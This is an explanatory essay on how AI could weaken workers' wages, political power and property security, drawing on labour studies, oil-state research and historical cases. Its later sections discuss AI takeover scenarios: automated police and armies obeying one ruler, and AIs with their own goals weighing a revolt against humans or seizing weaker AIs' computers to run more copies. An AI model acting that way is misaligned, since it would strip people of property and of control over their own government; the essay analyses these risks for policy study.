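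PJM has taken up part of this idea. In August it asked federal regulators to approve an extra auction to cover the shortage (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM said the plan would succeed only if states stopped the costs from falling on households. It also wants to connect large new data centres sooner if they agree to use less when power is short. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, would let them connect as fast as they liked, but they would be the first cut off in an emergency until they brought their own capacity. This resembles reserving energy for people, except that it applies only during a shortage and does nothing about the price at other times.

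This pressure did not depend on anyone's labour. Residents could refuse planning permission, regulators could rewrite the terms of supply, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, could negotiate the price cap because PJM needs the cooperation of the states it serves. The companies want permits, grid connections and customers. People who lost their wages would keep this kind of influence as long as their governments responded to them.

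The results have been mixed. The cap saved billions of dollars, but it did not return prices to their earlier level, and it may discourage some investors from building the plants that would lower them. When residents block a data centre, the developer may build it somewhere with weaker rules or fewer objectors.

In the November 2026 elections, candidates from both parties campaigned against rising utility bills and blamed data centres for them, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses of Congress. The AI policy publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. When technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, Reuters listed investors' fear that the new Congress would slow data centre construction as one of the reasons.

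## How the threat of automation weakens workers in pay talks

An employer can use a machine to hold down wages without buying it. If both sides know the machine could do the job, workers who hold out for more pay have less to threaten the employer with.

### The bargaining formula

Suppose a worker produces $100 worth of output a day, and her fallback without this job is $30 a day from benefits or a worse job. If the employer has nobody else to do the work, an agreement makes the two of them $70 a day better off in total. If they split that gain equally, she gets $35 on top of her fallback, so her wage is $65 a day.

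Then a machine comes on sale that does the same work for $50 a day. The employer will no longer pay her more than $50, so the gain from employing her shrinks to $20 and her wage falls to $40. In general,

wage = *b* + *s* × (*m* − *b*)

where *b* is the worker's fallback, *s* is the share of the gain she can win, and *m* is the most the employer would pay her. That limit is the value of her output or the cost of the machine, whichever is lower.

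| | Most the employer would pay | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $100 | $65 | $35 |
| Machine costs $50 a day | $50 | $40 | $60 |
| Machine costs $30 a day | $30 | $30 | $70 |

If the machine costs $30, the worker and her employer have nothing left to bargain over, and her pay has already fallen as far as it can. Below $30, the employer buys the machine. With the $50 machine, $25 a day moves from her to the employer, and her share of what she produces drops from 65% to 40%. Layoff figures would not capture this loss, because she still has her job.

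In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, employers compete for workers until the wage equals the cost of replacing them. In this example, the worker's wage is $10 below that cost because she is dealing with one employer and her only alternative pays $30. If other employers buy the machine too, that alternative would pay less. If it paid $20, her wage would fall to $35.

AI can also raise pay. If software helped her produce $140 a day and nothing could replace her, her wage would rise from $65 to $85. But if a $50 machine could produce the same $140 without her, she would still earn $40, and the employer would keep all the extra output. The threat of replacement has to be believable. A machine that takes two years to install, or makes mistakes that drive customers away, costs the employer much more than its price.

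### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

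Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

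Companies created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. According to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, base pay has not diverged either, though it excludes bonuses and company shares.

This is almost the reverse of the example, where pay falls and the job survives. One possible reason is that companies often have fixed pay scales. If the scale sets starting pay at $65 a day and a machine costs $50 a day, the company cannot offer a new recruit $40, so it leaves the post empty. Existing staff keep their pay for now, but they have fewer openings to move to, which weakens their position when they next ask for a raise.

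Higher interest rates might also explain the gap. The Federal Reserve raised rates steeply from March 2022, just before the gap opened, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment growth for young workers was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference was still 17.8 points after they adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the pattern also held when they left out technology firms and computer jobs.

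Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes much more difference, reducing the gap to 9.1 points. Adding interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. One possible explanation is that graduates are having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Another is that the adjustment may be removing part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. A similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree favours the second explanation.

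Differences in how people use AI also suggest that it is a cause. Employment of young workers fell mostly in occupations where people use Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But employment in exposed and unexposed jobs was already following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured how much of the decline AI caused.

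### Slower pay growth in exposed jobs

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo by Edlich and Slok, found the pattern that the formula predicts. Edlich and Slok use records of what people do with Claude to measure AI use in 321 occupations. With data from 2015 to 2025, they compare pay changes before and after 2023 in the occupations that use AI most with those in the rest. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the high-use occupations, and they found no detectable effect on employment. They suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down wages rather than cutting staff.

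They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. That would be 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the headline figure seems to describe how far pay has fallen behind, not a small change in its annual growth rate. Slok had changed his mind quickly. As late as 29 May, he published an article arguing that there was no evidence of AI causing unemployment, according to Fortune's *最新研究：AI并没抢走饭碗，但偷走了工资* (2026).

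Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a summary of a CNBC article. The loss is largest among service workers, at 24.3%, but that figure must depend on very few occupations. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, thinks AI could well be pushing down some wages but considers the sample too small to be convincing. He adds that part of the gap could come from pay rising elsewhere, since companies may spend more on other kinds of workers if AI makes software cheaper to develop.

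The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu also sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group, but he thinks evidence of harm to entry-level jobs is accumulating. He expects the eventual damage in the United States to show up more in wages than in the number of jobs, because American workers change jobs often and have a relatively weak safety net. In the formula, a weak safety net lowers workers' fallback, so they accept pay cuts they might otherwise refuse.

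His colleague David Autor warns that you can't predict what will happen to a job's pay just from knowing that the job is exposed to a technology. He and Neil Thompson compared two clerical jobs that computers changed. Over 40 years, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their wages fell by 13%. Computers took over the simpler parts of accounting and left work that needed more expertise. In stockrooms they took over much of the expert part, so more people could do what was left.

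Employers could replace an experienced inventory clerk with a lower-paid person using a computer, and the cost of doing so set the most they would pay the experienced clerk. AI could limit skilled workers' pay in the same way long before it can do their whole job.

Apollo's and Stanford's results are hard to reconcile, since Apollo found lower pay without fewer jobs and Stanford found the reverse. Stanford's result covers only young workers, who are too few to change the average for a whole occupation much. It also rests on far more data, so the evidence that AI has reduced entry-level hiring is currently stronger than the evidence that it has reduced wages.

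### Wages and the labour share in the wider economy

In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.8% of what the non-farm business sector produced, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to 凤凰网科技. This measure excludes government and farming, so it is not comparable with the figure of about 60% for national income as a whole. Wages and salaries also fell by 0.4% after inflation in the year to June.

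AI cannot explain most of the decline in the labour share, which was already under way in the early 2000s. Some researchers blame earlier kinds of automation and expect AI to speed up the decline. The recent weakness in pay may also have other causes. Wages rose unusually fast when workers were scarce during the pandemic, and wage growth has since returned to roughly its earlier pace. Well-paid industries such as technology have been cutting staff while restaurants, hotels and hospitals hire, which lowers the average wage even if nobody takes a pay cut.

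Several assessments find that AI has had little effect on the economy as a whole. *AI Boom Yet to Alter Labor Force or Wages, Says Report* (Mallett, 2026) described research that found no noticeable effect of AI on American jobs or wages since 2019. The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* (June 2026) called the effect on total employment muted so far, but found growing evidence of harm to junior workers in highly exposed occupations. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026), the economist Guy Berger reported that new claims for unemployment benefit were below 200,000 for a second week in late September, and that job advertisements on Indeed were above their year-earlier level for the first time in almost four years.

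The threat of automation can reduce pay even when everyone keeps their job, so a low number of layoffs is good evidence against mass replacement but only weak evidence about bargaining power. More job advertisements are better news for workers, because another job offer is an employee's best fallback in pay talks.

European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde told a European Parliament committee in February that AI was raising productivity without the feared waves of redundancies, according to Reuters' *ECB sees no wave of AI-led layoffs yet, Lagarde says* (2026). By October the bank's chief economist, Philip Lane, was more concerned about pay. Inflation was about twice the bank's 2% target, but workers had not demanded higher wages as they normally would. In a Dublin speech covered by WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), Lane said low hiring gave workers less scope to ask for compensation.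 He added that AI's potential to replace some kinds of labour could also weaken their bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce the labour share.

Lane was describing a risk, and he also said that AI had not yet changed labour-market trends. Weak demand and expensive credit can also make companies slow to hire. These causes are becoming harder to separate from AI, however. Lane thinks companies are borrowing so much to build AI that they are raising the cost of credit for everyone else, so AI could discourage a firm from hiring even if the firm never uses it.

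### Is policy or technology to blame?

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, March 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that technology has had little to do with the slow growth of most workers' pay. They blame deliberate policy choices that gave employers too much power. Their examples include the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, which had been $7.25 an hour since 2009. They say that blaming technology distracts attention from those choices, and that the best AI policy would be to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

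Bivens and Zipperer focus on two parts of the formula, the share of the gain a worker can win and her fallback, while AI threatens her wage by lowering the cost of the machine. All three matter, but the cheaper the machine, the less policy can do to raise her wage. Suppose a strong union can win the worker three-quarters of the gain instead of half. With no machine, her wage rises by $17.50, from $65 to $82.50. With a machine that costs $50, it rises by only $5, from $40 to $45. With a machine that costs $30, it does not rise at all.

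Their argument is therefore much more convincing about the past 40 years than about a future with AGI. It also applies now, while most jobs are still expensive to automate. A higher fallback helps a worker even when the machine is cheap, because she would not work for $40 a day if the government gave her $45 without a job. But if she asks for more than the machine costs, the employer will buy the machine, and the fallback will then protect her income but not her job.

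In July 2026, more than 200 economists and researchers, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". According to Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026), the signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and to build incentives and institutions that steer AI towards helping workers rather than displacing them. Korinek, who also works with Anthropic's economic research team, organised the statement with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham. He said that "AI may give us only a few years" to adapt.

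The signatories include Acemoglu, who sees no convincing evidence of lower wages yet, and senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who disagree about the present could sign because the statement is about preparing for what may come. It gives no timetable and proposes no particular laws, which probably helped attract so many names but doesn't show which policies they would support. Steering AI towards helping workers could mean taxing automation or just funding more research, and the companies whose executives signed might accept only one of these.

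### What unions have won and where they have failed

Unions have had the most success with contracts that make replacing workers slower or more expensive. In 2023, the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service for casino workers who lose their jobs to new technology. A casino that automated the job of a cook with 15 years' service would owe her $30,000. In the earlier example, terms like these that added $20 a day to the cost of the machine would raise the worker's wage from $40 to $50, even if the employer never paid any severance.

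Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days that year. Their contract prevents studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, but it does not stop studios from training AI on their scripts. Actors won the right to consent to digital copies and be paid for them, though studios can still create wholly artificial performers if they notify the union and bargain over it. Video-game performers later won a clause that lets them suspend their consent to new material from their digital copies during a strike. Without it, companies could have kept producing new material with the voices of striking performers.

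Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts had more bargaining power because their three-day strike in October 2024 closed ports that importers could not easily replace. They won a 62% raise over six years and a contract that bans fully automated terminals but allows some new equipment in return for job guarantees.

Workers have done worse when they asked lawmakers to keep people in jobs. The Teamsters union twice persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill requiring human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and again in 2024. In 2025 he vetoed a bill to restrict employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. WinFuture has since reported that California banned employers from using AI to fire people. That protects workers from unfair decisions by an algorithm, but managers can still decide to replace them with AI.

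Even a good contract mainly protects people who already have jobs. In 1960, dockworkers on the West Coast let employers mechanise in return for guaranteed earnings and early retirement for existing members. People who might have taken those jobs later got nothing and had no vote on the deal. The Stanford results suggest that AI is affecting the same group, young people whom companies never hire. Most of them could not turn to a union, since only about 6% of US private-sector employees belong to one.

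Some workers resist on their own. Fortune cites an April 2026 survey of 2,400 office workers and executives in the United States, Britain and Europe. In it, 29% admitted to undermining their company's AI strategy. Some refused to use the tools, and a few did poor work on purpose to make AI look ineffective. About 30% of those who admitted it said their main reason was fear of losing their job to AI. This resistance may delay a company's plans, but it wins workers no promises and gives managers another reason to prefer AI to workers.

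A company can also install its machines at plants that have no union. In January 2026, Hyundai's union in South Korea declared that no humanoid robot would enter the company's factories without the union's agreement. Hyundai had already announced that it would first use the robots at a plant in Georgia, in the United States, where the workers have no union.

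## Whether governments look after people they do not need

Workers who can no longer win much from an employer can still turn to the government. Whether it helps them may depend on why governments help anyone. If governments help people because they pay taxes and serve in armies, AI could remove that reason as well as the jobs.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think governments and companies invest in people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten whoever is in charge, through votes or revolt. The "intelligence curse" is what happens when the first reason disappears. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others for ordinary citizens. The argument in *The Intelligence Curse* has five steps:

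1. Companies replace workers with AI, so wages shrink and profits grow.
2. Governments collect less tax from wages and more from companies that make or use AI.
3. Educating people or keeping them healthy no longer raises future tax revenue.
4. Governments therefore cut schools and services, and a country that taxed AI to pay everyone an income might fall behind its rivals.
5. People with no money find it hard to make demands, so their rights weaken too.

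Many parents would still want a human to teach their children, but that keeps teachers in work only if somebody pays for the school.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes averaged 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rise in the corporate tax share towards these levels would be a warning sign, but the share alone is a poor guide to how a government will behave, since Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world.

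They expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to prepare their people for other work. Oil states also need people to run ministries and armies, but AI could eventually do that work.

The weakest step is the claim that competition with rival countries would force governments to abandon their citizens. Suppose a government spends a fifth of national output on keeping everyone at today's standard of living. If output grew tenfold and prices stayed the same, the same support would cost 2% of output, and a rival that spent nothing on its people would gain very little. Rising land and energy prices would increase the cost, but competition alone would rarely force a rich country to abandon its citizens, although a ruler might still want to keep the money.

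Governments have also built schools for reasons other than tax revenue. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that many undemocratic governments expanded primary education to teach obedience, often after unrest. A state with no use for workers might keep its schools open for the same reason, though pupils might not learn much that helped them.

### How one loss leads to another

People who lost their wages could try to use their political power to get an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could leave them more vulnerable. A government funded by income tax needs its citizens to work and pay tax. If it instead taxes AI companies and sends everyone a monthly payment, citizens depend on the government, which can threaten to stop the payments.

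The same problem affects culture, by which Kulveit and colleagues mean beliefs and values as well as art and media. If AI-made propaganda became very persuasive, voters might ask the government to control it, which would give officials more say over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would avoid that, but it would also reward whoever was best at persuading them. Companies would be well placed to do this because they could spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising, much as tobacco companies spent their own profits for decades.

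Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones, until voters were choosing between people who decided very little.

These links can also help people. Voters can win themselves an income and use it to pay for newspapers and campaigns. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the links between the economy, culture and the state have no built-in direction, but expect the pressure to adopt AI to push all three the same way. Oil states provide some evidence of what happens when a government's money stops coming from its people.

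### Does oil money make governments less democratic?

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from resources such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether such states are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He adjusted for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score.

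Ross estimated that being as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers, while mines and oil wells employ few people and pay a lot to the state, and data centres are more like oil wells than farms in this respect.

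Oil also did more damage in poor countries. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Comparing countries with one another can mislead, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

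Haber and Menaldo (2011) designed *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* to address this objection, using data going back to 1800 to follow countries over time. Greater reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, they found signs that this reliance reduced democracy in eight and increased it in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

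Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

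Andersen and Ross also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had looked at oil states without a comparison group. Most of those states became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

This reply is convincing about the direction of the effect but less so about its size. An extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by about one point out of 100 over five years if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several other methods and found no robust long-run effect.

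More evidence comes from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries where production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about nine percentage points more than the trend among these producers. Protests became more common and elections more competitive from around the time of the peak. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about a tenth of GDP after ten years. The peaks were spread over decades, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the pattern, though separate events around the time of each peak could. If AI revenue never peaked, people could not expect similar democratic gains.

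Oil seems to keep dictators in power more than it destroys democracies. In *The Political Resource Curse*, which covers 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, Wiens, Poast and Clark found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found signs of a resource curse in 100 developing countries when they ignored each country's existing institutions. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll found that oil had not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, which began pumping it in 2019, though that is only a few years of evidence.

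This is fairly good news for people who already live in democracies. But the oil money seems to have started doing harm when governments received it, and governments would have to collect money from AI companies to support people without jobs.

### Norway, Oman and Venezuela

| | Before the oil money | Who gets the money | Who has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Stable democracy with little corruption | The public, through services and a state investment fund | Voters |
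| Oman | Absolute monarchy with few public services | Citizens, through services and state jobs, and the ruling elite | The sultan, with an elected council that mainly advises |
| Venezuela | Dictatorship, with democracy following decades later | Public services and subsidies, party supporters and corrupt insiders | Voters at first, then increasingly the president and the army |

Norway had been a democracy since it became independent in 1905, more than 60 years before it struck oil. Its courts and civil service worked well, and its newspapers scrutinised the government. Voters could therefore insist that the oil money go into a public fund, which by 2025 held more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that countries without such institutions could easily copy this.

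Norway, however, has always had its people's work to rely on. Most of its government revenue still comes from sources other than oil and gas, mainly taxes on people and businesses in the rest of the economy. Norway's example shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but supporting a whole population that earns nothing would be harder.

Oman had no such institutions, but its people still benefited. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares it with Equatorial Guinea, another autocracy with about $8,000 of resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

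Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolution. In the 1960s and 1970s, left-wing rebels in Oman's Dhofar region wanted to overthrow the monarchy. Sultan Qaboos, who deposed his father in 1970, fought them with British help and built schools and clinics to win over their supporters. Among oil states worldwide, those that faced a movement trying to seize the central government had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than those that faced none. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own country.

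Drago and Laine object that a ruler who buys off a revolt can go back to repression once it is over. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last, because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around. Oman's experience so far supports their view, since the rebellion there ended in the mid-1970s and the services remain. But a sultan who could stop any protest before it began would have less to fear from cutting services.

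Oman's citizens also receive their share mostly because they are citizens, not because of their work. Foreigners make up more than 40% of the population and do much of the private-sector work, far more than citizens do, but they cannot vote and get few of the benefits. The economy needs these workers as a group, but employers can replace almost any one of them.

Venezuela was a dictatorship when oil production grew rapidly in the 1920s, but from 1958 it had four decades of elected governments. Much of their support depended on oil money, and the main parties lost that support after oil prices fell in the 1980s. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike to force him out, and production collapsed. Chávez kept the army's support, fired about 18,000 employees and brought in replacements. For several years he spent heavily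 on the poor, but he and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, also took control of the courts and the electoral authorities. When the economy collapsed in the 2010s, voters could no longer remove the government, and more than seven million people left the country.

The oil workers lost their strike even though they had about as much economic leverage as any group could have. Chávez could wait them out because soldiers obeyed him and enough people were willing to take the strikers' jobs.

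### Scarce workers after the Black Death

If people lose power when nobody needs their work, they might gain it when workers are scarce. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351, leaving landowners with too few people to farm their land.

In England, workers gained. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at pre-plague levels, but landowners broke it to attract one another's labourers. By the mid-fifteenth century, a day's pay bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague. Serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord and obliged them to work for him, had almost disappeared by 1500.

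In much of eastern Europe, lords tightened their control instead. A Polish law of 1496 made it very hard for peasants to leave their village, and another in 1520 required them to work for their lord at least one day a week. Russia's law code of 1649 bound peasants to the land permanently.

A shortage of workers can make forced labour either less or more likely. Acemoglu and the economist Alexander Wolitzky showed in a 2011 model that scarcity gives workers better alternatives if they run away, which makes force less effective. But it also makes each worker more valuable, so an employer gains more by using force. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that politics decided which effect was stronger. Peasants in western Europe had strong village communities that could resist a lord together, while many eastern villages were newer and had less practice at defending themselves.

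The comparison between east and west is imperfect. Serfdom in the east tightened mostly a century or more after the plague, when lords could sell grain to western cities. The plague may also have been much milder there. In 2022, Adam Izdebski and colleagues studied pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands across Europe and found that farming in Poland kept expanding when it should have shrunk if half the farmers had died. But labour was scarce in the east anyway, because the region had few people for its size.

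Being needed was therefore not enough to make people free. The case can't show whether people stay free once nobody needs them, since every lord in Europe still needed peasants. It does suggest one way AI could make people safer, because a ruler who doesn't need their labour has no reason to force them to work.

### Armies, riots and the vote

Rulers may also have needed ordinary people as soldiers. Drago and Laine describe how bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, usually from chariots. Iron was much more common, so states could equip large armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Automated weapons could reverse this change if a few people could command enough of them.

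Needing soldiers may have led some governments to extend the vote, but the two did not always go together. In 1918, after millions of men had served in the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30. Campaigners for the vote in Sweden had used the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun". But Prussia had conscripted its men for a century while giving the rich far more voting power than the poor, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

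Rulers have also extended the vote because they feared revolution. Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that money alone would not have calmed an angry public in nineteenth-century Europe, because people knew the government could stop paying once the unrest ended. The vote gave them some power to keep the payments coming.

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 provides unusually detailed evidence. In 1830 and 1831, English farm labourers burned hayricks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted these riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 constituencies and found that places with more riots nearby elected more politicians who supported reform. The labourers had therefore frightened propertied voters into change, but they gained little themselves. The act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm labourers had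 to wait until 1884. The courts also sent nearly 500 rioters to Australia.

Fear of unrest does not explain every extension of the vote. In a 2009 history of voting rights around the world, Adam Przeworski found that governments usually gave poorer men the vote after unrest, while women more often gained it because a party expected to win their support.

Automated police could change how much a ruler would concede to avoid a revolt. Suppose control of the country is worth $100 billion a year to him, and an unopposed revolt has a 10% chance of taking it. He could spend $6 billion on police and cut the chance to 2%. His total expected cost would then be $8 billion (the $6 billion plus 2% of $100 billion), so he would concede up to $8 billion a year to avoid a revolt altogether.

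| | Value of control | Cost of police | Chance revolt succeeds | Most he will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human police | $100 billion | $6 billion | 2% | $8 billion |
| Automated police | $100 billion | $1 billion | 0.1% | $1.1 billion |
| Automated police, much richer economy | $10 trillion | $1 billion | 0.1% | $11 billion |

If the country has 10 million people, automated police reduce what each person can win from $800 to $110. In an economy a hundred times richer, each could win $1,100, because the ruler has much more to lose. The people's share of the economy would be about a tenth of one per cent, down from 8% before policing was automated. This resembles Restrepo's forecast for wages, in which workers earn a shrinking share of a growing economy. The result depends on people keeping some chance of success and on policing staying cheap compared with concessions. If the police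 could stop every revolt, the ruler would concede at most what the police cost him.

### Can voters without jobs keep their power?

People can vote without having a job, as pensioners do. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks governments may well keep control of AI, either by regulating the companies or by owning many AI systems. Voters could then tax the owners heavily. He expects voters to be less tolerant of great fortunes once the economy no longer relies on rich people to build businesses, and he calls this outcome "pretty likely". Americans have already opposed data centres through votes and planning objections, without withholding any work.

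Rights can also outlast the reason for granting them. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and now has a much smaller army than during the Vietnam War, but no party has proposed limiting the vote to soldiers. However, the government still needed Americans' taxes and work, so this example shows only that rights can survive a reduced need for soldiers.

A vote matters only if leaders who lose elections give up power, and people may have to make them do it. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A commander later testified that he was ordered to drag lawmakers out but did not do it. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. Machines built to obey the president would probably have removed them.

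Kulveit and colleagues therefore see automated security forces as a particular danger. Governments may like AI police and officials because they would not take bribes, build a following or disobey for reasons of conscience. Cheap surveillance could also let a government find the organisers of a protest before anyone else joined it.

Much would depend on whom these systems obeyed. Alexander suggests that the government ask AI companies to make their models follow its instructions over the company's when the two conflict. That would protect an elected government from a company, but not voters from a president who refused to leave office. To protect voters, the machines would have to refuse illegal orders or require approval from a court or parliament as well. Citizens would also need a way to check that nobody had secretly changed the instructions, which is much harder than asking whether soldiers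 are loyal to the constitution.

The argument that voters can keep their power is strong while people still staff the police, the army and the courts. It becomes much weaker once one person can command all of them without anyone else's cooperation, which could happen before or after most people lose their jobs. Military competition would make it hard for a country to keep human soldiers if its rivals automated their armies. Police forces have no foreign rivals, so a country could keep human officers with little risk, though a ruler with an automated army could still send it into the streets.

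## Whether property rights would protect people who do not work

People who had lost their wages, and perhaps much of their say in politics, could still own houses, land and shares. If machines did all the work, most people would have to be rentiers, living on income from property, or rely on someone who was. Their safety would then depend on whether the machines' owners, or the machines themselves, had a reason to respect property claims they could easily ignore.

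### Why robbing people could worry other owners

Guive Assadi begins with Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war with Alaska. They don't do this partly because other Americans care about Alaskans. But Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and would have less reason to look after what they own. For example, a restaurant owner who might soon lose the business has little reason to clean the floor.

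He argues that AI systems with property of their own would think about humans in the same way. He therefore wants AIs with lasting goals to be able to earn wages, make contracts, and own land and shares. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work for money to buy them, and it would have to weigh what it might gain from a revolt against what it might lose. This is the strongest argument that property rights would protect people who do not work, because it doesn't require AIs to hire people or to like them.

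Nor does it require AIs to share a human instinct for property. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers made good hunters share their meat and sometimes killed those who refused. He thinks property is secure in modern societies because each owner expects the others to respect it.

His main evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took crops from peasants and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot explain all of these losses. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took farms and factories from the people who ran them. Taking shares from people who do not work in a factory would not stop anyone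 from working there.

AXRP's host, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, similarly objected that AIs could treat owners who work differently from owners who don't, so those who work would have nothing to fear. Assadi answered that no AI could count on staying useful, because newer models would eventually replace it. It would then be living on its savings, like the humans.

AIs that never became obsolete might still depend on AIs that could. In Filan's example, the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker ones do 40% and people do none. If the best AIs robbed people, the weaker ones, which could become obsolete themselves, might strike or demand higher pay. Filan replied that the best AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that simple jobs would still need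 small, cheap models.

Even a slight fear of further seizures could be enough to protect people's wealth. Suppose people own 5% of all wealth, and total wealth grows by 10% a year. Seizing the 5% would make the other owners about 5% richer. If this fear then slowed growth to 9.9% a year, they would lose that gain within about 50 years. If people owned only 0.5%, the gain would disappear in five years. But if the other owners were certain that only people's wealth would be seized, growth would not slow at all.

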